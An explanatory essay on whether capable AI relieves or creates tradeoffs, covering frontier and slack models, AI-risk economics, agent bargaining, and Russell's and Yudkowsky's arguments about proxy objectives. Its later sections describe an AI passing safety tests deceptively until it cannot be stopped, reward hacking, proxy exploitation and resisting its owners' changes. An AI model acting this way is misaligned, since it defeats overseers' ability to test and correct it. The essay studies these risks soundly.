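# Does More Capable AI Relieve Tradeoffs or Create New Ones?

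## What a frontier, slack and an omitted variable are

A tradeoff is a choice in which getting more of one good means getting less of another. People hold two views about how more capable artificial intelligence (AI) will affect tradeoffs. On the optimistic view, capable systems produce more of everything, so people have to give up less. On the worried view, these systems also make new things possible, and some of these use up goods that nobody had needed to protect, such as human oversight, attention or the natural environment.

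Software shows both possibilities on a small scale. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a description of a fault or a missing feature, edits the program's files and submits the result. Agents are usually judged by automated tests, and a better agent passes more of them, so its owner gets more working software. But people also have to review each change before it goes in, and be able to read and modify the code later. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 changes written by AI agents. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the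 project's standards. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Automated tests don't measure how hard code will be to build on later or how much of a reviewer's time it takes. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents do a second task that built on existing code. Either a human or an agent had written that code, and both versions passed the same tests. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, the agent completed the second task less often when it started from agent-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, concludes that human attention becomes the scarce resource as agents produce more work.

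### The two-good picture

In this example, an agent can divide a budget of 10 between two goods, x and y. Good x is measured output, such as working features. Good y, such as readable code, is something else valued by the agent's *principal*, the person or body the agent acts for. The starting point is (3, 3), or three units of each good.

The *feasible set* is all the outcomes the agent could bring about with its resources and skills. Here those are the points where x + y ≤ 10 and neither good is below zero. The *option set* is all the actions the agent could take, such as editing a file, deleting a comment or submitting a change. New capabilities add actions to the option set, which usually enlarges the feasible set too.

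The *frontier*, or Pareto frontier, is the set of feasible outcomes in which no good can increase unless another falls. Here it is the straight line x + y = 10. The starting point, (3, 3), lies inside the frontier because it uses only 6 of the 10 units. *Slack* is the distance between the current position and the frontier, which here is 4 units. While slack remains, several goods can improve at once. The agent could move to (5, 5), which increases both goods, or put all 4 units into x and reach (7, 3), which leaves y unchanged. Beyond (7, 3), each further unit of x requires giving up a unit of y.

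The agent's instructions determine which of these points it aims for. Principals rarely write down everything they care about, and often could not, so they give the agent a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for the full list. Anything the principal values that the proxy leaves out is an *omitted variable*. If the agent's score is x alone, then y is an omitted variable, and the agent has no reason to prefer (7, 3) to (7, 1). Neth's everyday examples of proxies in *Against Proxy Optimization* are test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. A proxy can also include everything the principal values but weight it wrongly, as when a principal who cares about x twice as much as y tells the agent to maximize x + y. Neth sets that case aside and concentrates on proxies that leave some goods out.

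A *floor* is the lowest level to which a variable can fall. Some floors are natural, such as zero for y in the picture, and law or design can set others. If the project rejects every change that takes readability below 2, the agent has to stop at (8, 2), however much going further would raise its score. Without such a rule, an agent that maximizes x ends at (10, 0). There is a theorem that omitted variables fall to their floors in much more general settings.

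The straight line is a simplification, because along it each extra unit of x always requires giving up one unit of y. Neth has a two-good example that also starts from (3, 3), but there the feasible outcomes satisfy 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, which makes the frontier a curve that bulges outward. With y held at 3, x can rise only to about 3.58 before the slack is gone. At that point, increasing x a little more requires giving up one and a half times as much y. By the time y reaches zero, with x at about 4.25, the rate has risen to 19 units of y for each unit of x. When the frontier curves this way, giving up some of an omitted good at first yields a substantial gain in the other good, but the gain shrinks to almost nothing as the omitted good runs out.

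In both versions, whether the move from (7, 3) to (10, 0) is bad depends on what the principal wants. On the straight line the total stays at 10, so a principal who is happy to trade the two goods one for one loses nothing, but a principal who needs some of both loses a lot.

### Three things that "more capable" can mean

When people say an AI system has become more capable, they may mean any of three changes, which the picture shows separately.

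One is an *outward shift* of the frontier. The budget grows from 10 to 14, or the same budget achieves more, and outcomes such as (7, 7) become feasible. A coding agent that writes clear, working code at half the former cost shifts its owner's frontier outward.

Another is *catching up*, where the frontier stays at x + y = 10 and the agent moves closer to it, for instance from (3, 3) to (7, 3). The agent has found improvements that were already available.

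The last is *new reach*, in which the agent becomes able to trade a variable it could not affect before. Suppose that at first no action in the option set affects y, which stays at 3, so the best the agent can do is (7, 3). If the agent then gains an action that turns y into x, the budget is still 10 and no new outcome beats (7, 3) on both goods, but the points from there down to (10, 0) become feasible. The omitted variable y is now an *exposed variable*. Something similar has happened to reviewers' time. A tool that only suggests the next line can hardly flood a project with submissions, because a human programmer still has to put each one together, but an agent that submits its own changes can send far more than reviewers have time to read.

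An outward shift of the frontier and an agent catching up to it can look the same to an observer. Suppose the world moves from (3, 3) to (7, 3). Perhaps the budget was 10 all along and the agent has used up the slack. Or perhaps the budget was 6, so that (3, 3) was already on the frontier, and has since grown to 10. Someone who believes the budget is growing would expect further gains in one quantity without a loss in the other, while someone who believes the agent was using up slack would expect further gains to require such a loss.

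Economists ran into this problem when they tried to explain why countries grow richer. Nishimizu and Page (1982), in *Total Factor Productivity Growth, Technological Progress and Technical Efficiency Change*, proposed splitting productivity growth into progress in the technology itself and changes in how efficiently producers apply it. The older method, growth accounting, cannot make that split. As Krüger (2020), in *Long-run productivity trends*, explains, it identifies technological change only if efficiency has stayed constant, and otherwise it estimates some mixture of the two. Krüger uses the Malmquist index instead, which is the product of two factors:

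productivity change = efficiency change × technology change

Efficiency here means how close a producer is to the frontier. In the first story above, the agent starts at 6/10 of what is possible and finishes at 10/10, so efficiency change is 1.67 and technology change is 1. In the second story, the agent is fully efficient throughout, so efficiency change is 1, and the frontier moves out by a factor of 10/6, so technology change is 1.67. The index is 1.67 in both cases. To separate the two factors, an analyst has to know where the frontier was. Krüger estimates it by comparing 93 countries, but a manager with one coding agent and one project has no similar group to compare.

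An outward shift of the frontier, even if measured well, may not have helped anyone yet. Førsund (2015), in *On the interpretation of Farrell efficiency measures and the Malmquist productivity index*, warns that the frontier part of the index measures the potential gain rather than the gain producers actually made. If the budget rises from 10 to 14 while the world stays at (3, 3), slack doubles from 4 to 8 and people have the same as before.

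An observer who records only x can easily misread new reach too. Suppose x rises from 7 to 10. If the observer assumes that y is still 3, they will naturally infer that the budget has grown to 13. In fact the budget is still 10, and y has fallen from 3 to 0. A rise in measured output is therefore weak evidence of an outward shift unless somebody has also checked the goods that the measure leaves out.

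The optimistic view relies on outward shifts of the frontier and on the slack that better agents will find and use. People who hold the worried view can accept both, but they stress what agents become newly able to do and what those agents do once the slack is gone.

### Why weak optimizers seldom meet tradeoffs

An optimizer is anything that searches for outcomes with a higher score, and a stronger one can raise the score further. Suppose an agent adds one unit to x in each round and draws on the idle budget first. For four rounds x rises and y stays at 3. Then y falls by one each round, reaching zero after the seventh. A weak agent that completes only three or four rounds before its principal replaces it will never reach the tradeoff, and from its record x will seem able to grow without harm to anything else. A strong agent may complete all seven rounds before anyone checks.

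The tradeoff exists from the start, but nobody has to notice it while there is slack. Economists express this with a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of a limited resource would improve the best achievable result. According to *Shadow Values and Complementary Slackness*, a short teaching text, a constraint that does not bind has a shadow price of zero. For example, a workshop with too few workers and some idle machines gains nothing from another machine. Similarly, while 4 units of budget lie idle, the 3 units in y do not limit x, so nobody has to work out what y is worth or write a rule to protect it.

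Between x = 3 and x = 7, each extra unit of x raises the total of both goods by one, so a principal who has seen only that stretch will reasonably take x, the proxy objective, as a better guide to the total than it is. Past 7, the total stops rising. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of breakdown "extremal", meaning that optimization pushes the proxy into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. They add that the importance of such effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy.

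Slack makes it possible to spare the omitted good, but the agent may still harm it. An agent that scores only x may go from (3, 3) to (7, 1) simply because that route was easier, leaving two units of budget unused. The harm to y is then carelessness, and the principal can prevent it by mentioning y, without losing any x. At the frontier, the same request would reduce x. One practical way to tell the two situations apart is therefore to ask for the missing good and see whether the measured one falls. METR thinks better prompting would probably resolve many of the code-quality problems its maintainers found. If that is right, and if the agents would still produce as many working features, much of the unreadable code in that study did not result from a tradeoff.

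The frontier may also keep moving while the agent approaches it. If the budget grows by 1 each year while the agent raises x by 2, the original slack of 4 lasts four years. After that, the agent has to take one unit a year from y, which reaches zero by the end of the seventh year. If the budget grows by 2 or more a year, an agent that uses idle budget first never has to reduce y. On this arithmetic, the optimizer's strength matters less than whether it uses up slack faster than new slack appears.

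## The case that capable AI relieves tradeoffs

People who expect capable AI to relieve tradeoffs give three main reasons, which don't depend on one another. If the total to be shared grows enough, rivals gain little by fighting over shares. As societies get richer, they become willing to pay more for safety and for other goods they used to neglect. And better tools help people find solutions that need no sacrifice, including bargains that are too hard to arrange today.

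### When the total grows a thousandfold

Eric Drexler, who writes about the long-term effects of technology, made the argument from abundance in a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference and in a 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopia" is his word for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

Drexler's model has two parties, A and B, who divide a stock of resources worth 1, so whatever A gains, B loses. He assumes that each party's utility, the value it gets from its resources, rises with the logarithm of the amount. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is therefore worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This assumption alone doesn't reconcile the parties, because each still wants a larger share at the other's expense.

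If A and B begin with 0.5 each and the total grows by 50 percent, an even split gives them 0.75 each. But if A takes 90 percent of the new total, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. If the total instead grows to 1,000 and A takes 90 percent, B still receives 100, which is 200 times the starting amount. The table shows the changes in utility, using natural logarithms.

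| New total | A's gain from an even split | A's gain from taking 90% | B's change if A takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

Taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.59 to A's utility in both rows. This more than doubles A's gain if the total grows by 50 percent, but increases it by less than a tenth if the total grows a thousandfold. Drexler then considers risk. A party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance and may lose what it would have had by cooperating. If a failed attempt leaves A with its original 0.5, the attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is above 41 percent with 50 percent growth, or above 92 percent with thousandfold growth.

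These figures depend heavily on what happens if the attempt fails. If B then gets the 90 percent and A gets the rest, A needs a 73 percent chance of success whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000, so abundance doesn't affect the decision. The argument is therefore strong for conflicts that could destroy the expansion itself, such as a major war, and much weaker for disputes that leave production intact, such as lobbying over who pays tax. Drexler partly answers this objection, because he thinks the logarithm overstates how much people want the larger share. He says most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall. If he is right, even modest losses from fighting could outweigh the difference between 500 and 900.

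Drexler also requires that the parties understand the prospect in advance and treat it as a single decision. He gives 3.5 percent a year as typical growth for the world economy. At that rate, a 50 percent expansion takes about 12 years and a thousandfold one about 200. Governments that plan a decade ahead therefore face a series of small expansions, each of which gives them strong reasons to grab a larger share. Capable AI would have to bring the whole expansion within their planning horizon, and they would have to believe that it would. In 2018 Drexler thought policymakers would not seriously discuss such claims. He proposed that researchers and unofficial diplomats draft agreements early, so that governments would have them ready once events had discredited the old assumptions.

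Foresight can also make things worse. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a forum post that restates Drexler's case, raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) A government that expects a thousandfold expansion may also expect the early leader to dictate how the gains are divided.

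The value of *positional goods*, such as status, lies in having more than other people, so no amount of production can put everyone at the top. Drexler accepts that this limits his argument, but replies that abundance can end poverty without changing anyone's rank. In his example, the billionaires build starships and the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. This should satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not those who want a higher one. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem. His answer is defences good enough that a richer neighbour is no threat, which he believes are possible but says need more study.

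Other wants are insatiable. For an actor who values the thousandth unit as much as the first, trying to take 90 percent is worthwhile at a 56 percent chance of success, instead of 92 percent. Few people want consumption this way, but some may have moral aims that work like this. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want, may fall far short of the best feasible future. He guesses, for illustration, that a future in which humanity survives will be worth less than a tenth of the best one. People who care about that shortfall will still have something to compete for. But the series also treats trade and compromise as one way to a near-best future, since people with different aims may each be able to give up things that matter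 less to them for things that matter more.

Who owns the gains also matters, because A's restraint in Drexler's model comes from B's ability to resist. A key assumption of *Mapping Positive Visions* is that power stays spread widely enough that nobody can impose an outcome alone. If A owns the machines and B can do nothing about it, A has no selfish reason to share. But giving B a tenth of the thousandfold total would lower A's result by only about 0.1 on the table's scale, so even slight goodwill would be enough for A to share.

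### Why richer societies buy more safety

Growth economists make an argument that doesn't depend on rivals bargaining. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them, and being alive to enjoy all their consumption is worth more. They should therefore give up a larger share of it for safety and for amenities such as clean air. The size of that share depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. In the standard utility function, that value is proportional to c<sup>−γ</sup>, where c is consumption and γ (gamma) measures how fast the value falls. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case) and to a quarter if γ is 2.

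Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies this to an AI that raises consumption at a rate g, say 10 percent a year, but carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Another year of use brings extra growth of g, and it costs δ multiplied by the value of the life that would be lost. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c. Dividing it by u′(c), the value of one more unit of consumption, converts it into consumption, and dividing again by c gives v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until growth has raised v from 6 to 10.

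| γ | v if consumption doubles | Consumption when society stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 13 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 2 or 3, modest growth makes people much less willing to risk their lives. Utility has an upper limit at these values, so even infinite consumption can raise it only by a limited amount. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI delivers infinite consumption immediately, and finds that society should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 7.1 percent if γ is 2 and 2.6 percent if γ is 3.

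The logarithmic case leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, that society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. But this result is sensitive to δ. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5, already below today's v, and society should not run the AI at all. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration.

In his model, large gambles can also be worth taking at higher values of γ if AI extends life. With γ at 2 and consumption growing at 10 percent, cutting the ordinary death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent raises the acceptable one-time risk of extinction from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so a rich society that values life highly may take a big risk to get more of it.

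Jones's society can only run the AI or stop it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let society pay to make its technology safer. They write the yearly probability of catastrophe, the hazard rate, as

δ = δ̄ × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

A is the level of technology, which is also the most society could consume, and x is the fraction it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, by spending on protection or banning risky production methods. The exponent α measures how fast danger grows with technology, β measures how well restraint reduces it, and δ̄ is a constant. In an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, consumption was the source of the danger. According to a forum summary of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that dangerous technology is the more likely source. In the newer equation, technology raises the risk directly.

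The model assumes that β is greater than α. If β is 2 and α is 1, doubling technology while holding consumption constant halves both x and the hazard rate. Technology therefore moves the frontier between consumption and safety outward, even though it raises the hazard rate at any fixed x.

Whether society uses this opportunity depends on γ. Early on, people are poor and the future they might lose is not yet worth much, so a planner who weighs consumption against the future consumes everything, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Later the planner begins to hold consumption back, and the hazard rate peaks and falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with models in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

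The hazard rate falls fast enough for long-run survival only if γ is greater than 1. On the best path, the benefit of consuming 1 percent more must equal the harm from the added risk. The benefit is proportional to C<sup>1−γ</sup>, where C is consumption, and the harm is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard rate must shrink too. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow because the yearly risks add up without limit. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level. In both of these last two cases, catastrophe eventually happens.

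In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, α and β are 1 and 2, and technology grows by 2 percent a year. In the long run the fraction consumed falls by 1.2 percent a year, but consumption grows by 0.8 percent and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent, so people get more of both consumption and safety. The chance of surviving indefinitely from the present is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would add about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the inputs partly to match a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, so the simulation is an illustration, not a forecast. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. If growth is below that rate, slowing it further would reduce both consumption and safety.

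The model predicts otherwise under several conditions. If β is no greater than α, safety measures cannot keep up with the danger unless consumption falls towards zero. If the risk comes from developing technologies rather than from having them, stopping development altogether is safest. In that case, faster development raises total risk if doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly danger and nobody adjusts policy. If a planner is holding consumption back, acceleration does harm only if the danger rises much more steeply with speed than this.

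The favourable result depends most on policy, because it requires somebody to respond to the danger as it grows. In one example, safety measures instead improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technology, and speeding up technology can lower the chance of survival to zero.

In these models, the same planner enjoys the consumption and bears the risk. In practice, a company may keep the profits while the public bears most of the risk, and growing richer gives the company little reason to protect anyone else. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that fear of falling behind rivals can drive dangerous spending however rich everyone is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people may lock in an AI's values before they realize that consumption raises the risk, and may then never take the measures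 the curve depends on.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. If γ is 2, Jones's formula gives a v of 2.5 for someone with half the average American consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average. At g/δ = 5, the poorer person would run the AI and the richer one would not. But this assumes that both receive the 10 percent growth. If the AI's owners keep the gains from that growth, the poorer person bears the same risk without benefiting.

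Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of growth. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments now spend far too little on existential risk, even by conventional economic standards. The growth argument therefore supports a conditional claim, because wealth makes safety more affordable and more attractive to those who would bear the loss, but doesn't give them the power to decide.

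### Better tools and cheaper bargains

Sometimes a tradeoff can be relieved by *decoupling*, which means getting more of a good without more of the harm that used to come with it. For example, generating power has usually produced emissions, but Drexler expects very cheap solar energy to increase the power supply, shrink its environmental footprint and even run machines that remove carbon from the air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention vaccines and early detection of new diseases. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens can reduce the danger from many laboratories at once, so its cost need not grow with the number of experiments. AI that is better at research should find more solutions like these, and sooner.

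But somebody has to ask for them, and a company whose factory fills the next street with fumes has little reason to set its AI looking for a cleaner process. One solution, from the economist Ronald Coase, is to let the people affected make a deal. Suppose a delivery truck's fumes cost the residents of a street $5 in total, and a detour would cost the driver $3. If the driver is entitled to use the street, the residents can pay $4 for the detour, which leaves each side $1 better off, a total gain of $2. Economists call the costs of finding one another, agreeing on terms and enforcing them *transaction costs*. If these come to more than $2, nobody makes the deal. When they fall, people can use slack that they couldn't use before.

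In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier argues that AI agents could bring most of these costs close to zero. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If a child has asthma, the parent's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, all the agents drop their prices at once. Unlike a ban, a price can distinguish serious harms from trivial ones. Ten thousand residents could also form a coalition against a factory's emissions almost instantly, which would take months to organize today.

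Others have since taken up the idea. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes AI as already "collapsing" transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce these costs dramatically in digital markets, but note that users will trade off the quality of decisions against the effort saved. *Mapping Positive Visions* combines Krier's argument with Drexler's, arguing that abundance makes cooperation attractive and easier bargaining makes it practical.

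Some transaction costs are useful, though. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that the effort of applying for a job used to show real interest, and that AI now makes it trivial to send customized applications in bulk.

Krier also discusses several other difficulties, including the hold-out, a resident who demands an absurd sum before letting a building project go ahead. He suggests that homeowners privately state the least they would accept, and that software turn the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price. Someone who asks for too much then risks losing the deal for everyone. Owners still have an incentive to exaggerate, because if all of them must agree, the common price has to reach the highest demand. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, so that anyone who prices a house at $10 million to block a project pays tax on $10 million.

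Wealth is a more basic problem. Another reader on the Cosmos Institute site, where the essay appeared, objected that a world of contracts for everything would favour the rich, who would have better agents. Krier expects agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He also proposes publicly funded vouchers for agents, and deciding questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of payments.

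Equally good agents would still represent people with unequal means. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Who pays also depends on who holds the right to begin with. If the residents in the truck example were entitled to clean air, the driver would still take the detour, but the residents would pay nothing instead of $4. Bargaining can protect a good cheaply once somebody holds a right to it, but it can't settle who should hold that right. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

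Governments are another difficulty because no outside authority can make them keep their side of a deal. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make it politically damaging for them to break their word. He also accepts that some losses cannot be compensated. Someone who intends to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no payment could make up for a technology that lets one person threaten civilization. In such cases, he wants the state to prohibit the act outright.

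## The case that capable AI finds new things to give up

People who hold the worried view are mainly concerned about goods that nobody has noticed are at risk, and that safety spending and bargains therefore don't protect. They argue that an AI with an incomplete goal will sacrifice these goods, and that greater capability gives it more ways to do so.

### Why omitted variables go to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, describes a system that optimizes over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people who care about one of those variables may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

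Suppose a delivery company tells a routing system to minimize delivery times and doesn't mention driving speed or rest breaks. Driving faster always saves time and breaks always add time, so the system sets the speed as high as the vans can go and schedules no breaks. It would choose a sensible speed only if that speed happened to minimize delivery times.

If the objective and the limits are all linear, as on the line x + y = 10, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the feasible set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved the more general theorem, which Neth discusses, about omitted variables and their minimum values.

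Russell qualifies his claim with "often". The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is less obvious when a system only has to bring its variables to plausible values. For example, a factory that needs to make its usual number of widgets can leave most other things as they are. But as the post's title suggests, a system can also do harm by trying to make a result more certain.

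Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, made a similar point on Arbital, a wiki he and other researchers wrote for between about 2015 and 2017. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a strange one, at the edge of what is possible. Its main example comes from Bill Hibbard, who once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, in the hope that this would make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. The vagueness of the word "smile" is part of the trouble. It might produce an odd result by bad luck, but a system that maximizes the number of smiles will seek one out, because smaller faces leave room for more of them.

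His other example is an AI that has to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. The owner might then try a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. But the AI can still raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building more machines, in case one breaks or somebody empties the cauldron.

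Suppose the owner instead accepts any plan with a 99.9 percent chance of success. Pouring four buckets and stopping would qualify, but so would flooding the workshop. Some other part of the system, such as one that favours plans taking up less disk space, could then lead the system to choose the flood.

These examples depend on a system that can search through a huge range of plans and carry out the one it picks. An automatic tap with the same goal would do no harm, because it can't build anything. The examples also depend on human values being complicated. If people could write down everything they cared about, the highest-scoring plan would be the one they wanted, however strange it looked.

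Yudkowsky suggested several approaches, all of which he regarded as difficult and unsolved. Designers could include everything people value in the goal. They could also limit how hard every part of the system optimizes, or make the system prefer plans with little effect on anything people consider important.

### How a safe goal becomes unsafe

The same goal can work well for years and then fail once an AI has new ways to pursue it. Yudkowsky calls this a context disaster. Arbital's *Context disaster* opens with a fable in which programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers change its goal to rule that out. Then it reads about heroin, which is another way to make people smile.

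Yudkowsky gives a formal version. Let V be how good an outcome is for people, with zero as the value of never running the AI, and let U be the AI's own measure of success. At first the AI chooses from a small set of policies, and π₁ is the one with the highest expected U. After it becomes more capable it chooses from a larger set, and π₂ is the new winner. The problem he calls "more options, more problems" occurs when

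E[V | π₁] > 0 but E[V | π₂] < 0

E[V | π₁] means the expected value of V if the AI follows π₁. If π₁ is still available in the larger set, the AI switches to π₂ only because it expects a higher U, so anyone who measures only U will see an improvement.

Something similar has happened to human tastes. Liking sugar and fat led people to nourishing food when the choices were fruit, nuts and meat, but then people invented ice cream. The If Anyone Builds It page *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* uses ice cream as an example of a radically new option. It argues that we shouldn't be reassured if an AI misbehaves only in extreme cases, because new technology can create those cases.

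Sometimes the harmful option was always available, but the designer failed to think of it. Arbital calls this an *Unforeseen maximum*. In a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek improvements in how well it can compress its sensory data. He expected this to motivate science and art, since finding a pattern makes data easier to compress. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would achieve larger gains by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing. The AI could repeat this forever without learning anything about the world.

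A weak AI with few options may pass every safety test without any deception and still behave differently when it has more options. This is a problem for what the philosopher John Danaher called the "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe, which proposes testing an AI thoroughly while it is still weak or confined. Yudkowsky compares such tests to drawing balls from one barrel to learn about another, which works only if the barrels are alike.

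A more capable AI might also pass tests on purpose. In the fable, the AI realizes that its programmers would change its goal if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this a "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky compared the AI to a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars from someone on Wednesday. If the victim asks him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, he will hand them over just as an honest person would, so the test reveals almost nothing. Danaher worried that no evidence could then count in an AI's favour. Yudkowsky replied that evidence could come from elsewhere, such as a permanent record of the AI's reasoning that captures its first thought of hiding something.

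According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, an introduction to the Arbital pages, researchers would now call a context disaster "misgeneralization". Yudkowsky's formula shows that such a failure is possible, but a larger option set could just as well contain a policy that is better for people than π₁. Those who worry about this failure therefore need a reason to expect U and V to diverge as capability grows.

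### How capability pulls goods apart

The decoupling argument provides such a reason, starting with an explanation of why crude goals often work. In the simplest models of proxy objectives, an agent can set each variable as it likes, within its budget, but real agents choose actions, and one action usually affects many things that people care about. A video platform's recommender, for example, can affect its users' well-being only by choosing what to show them, and a good documentary may hold their attention, teach them something and give them a topic for dinner. In the states that are easy to reach, the things people value therefore tend to rise together, and a recommender designed to raise one will usually raise others too.

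Separating things that usually come together takes skill. An AI that can work out how to generate electricity without emissions may also be able to work out how to hold people's attention without giving them anything they value.

A proxy is harder to exploit when it includes more goods. If a recommender's score counts only viewing time, it can score well with cliffhangers that leave people annoyed. If the score also counts return visits, exploiting it takes something that keeps people watching and brings them back but still leaves them worse off. A better proxy therefore stays safe up to a higher level of capability. According to this argument, the more capable a system is, the less its proxy can differ from what people value before the system starts to do harm.

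For example, suppose a recommender has 10 units of effort to spend, and the platform's owner truly values engagement plus three times well-being. The recommender's score is engagement plus w times well-being, where w is a weight the designers chose. The table shows what one unit of effort achieves with each tactic.

| Tactic | Engagement | Well-being | True value | Smallest safe w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
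| Better content | 1 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Cliffhangers | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Provocation tailored to each user | 7 | −3 | −2 | 1.5 |

At first the recommender can only look for better content. Even if w is zero, so that the score ignores well-being, all 10 units go into better content and the true value is 40. Once the recommender learns to use cliffhangers, which bring in twice the engagement, well-being becomes an exposed variable. The recommender will then keep choosing better content only if w is above 0.5.

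Suppose the designers respond by surveying users and raising w to 1. This is still far below the true weight of 3, but it is enough to make the recommender favor better content, which now scores 2 per unit of effort, over cliffhangers, which score 1. Then the recommender becomes able to predict what will provoke each user. Provocation scores 4 per unit, so the recommender switches to it. Its total score doubles from 20 to 40, while the true value falls from 40 to −20. The designers' error in w was 2 throughout, but the largest error they could make before the recommender abandoned better content fell from 2.5 to 1.5 once provocation became possible.

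But the margin doesn't have to shrink. If the same advance also makes the recommender three times as good at finding better content, that tactic scores 6 per unit when w is 1, while provocation still scores 4, so the recommender stays with better content. For the decoupling argument to hold, capable systems must discover harmful tactics, and those tactics must improve faster, by the proxy's measure, than the ones that serve people well.

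### The race with value learning

Designers can also reduce the proxy's error. In value learning, a system uses people's feedback or behavior to work out what they want, and more capable systems should be better at this. Both the error and the margin of error may fall as AI improves. People are safe if the error stays below the margin, even though the proxy is never perfect, but otherwise the system will destroy much of what they value.

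In the recommender example, the designers need to raise w above 1.5 before the recommender learns to provoke people. Other safety measures can widen the margin. For example, an enforceable ban on tailoring content to users' weaknesses would remove the provocation tactic and restore the margin to 2.5. Acting late matters less if the harm is reversible, as when a platform can withdraw a bad recommender and train another. It matters much more if the system can prevent its owners from changing it, as in Yudkowsky's fable.

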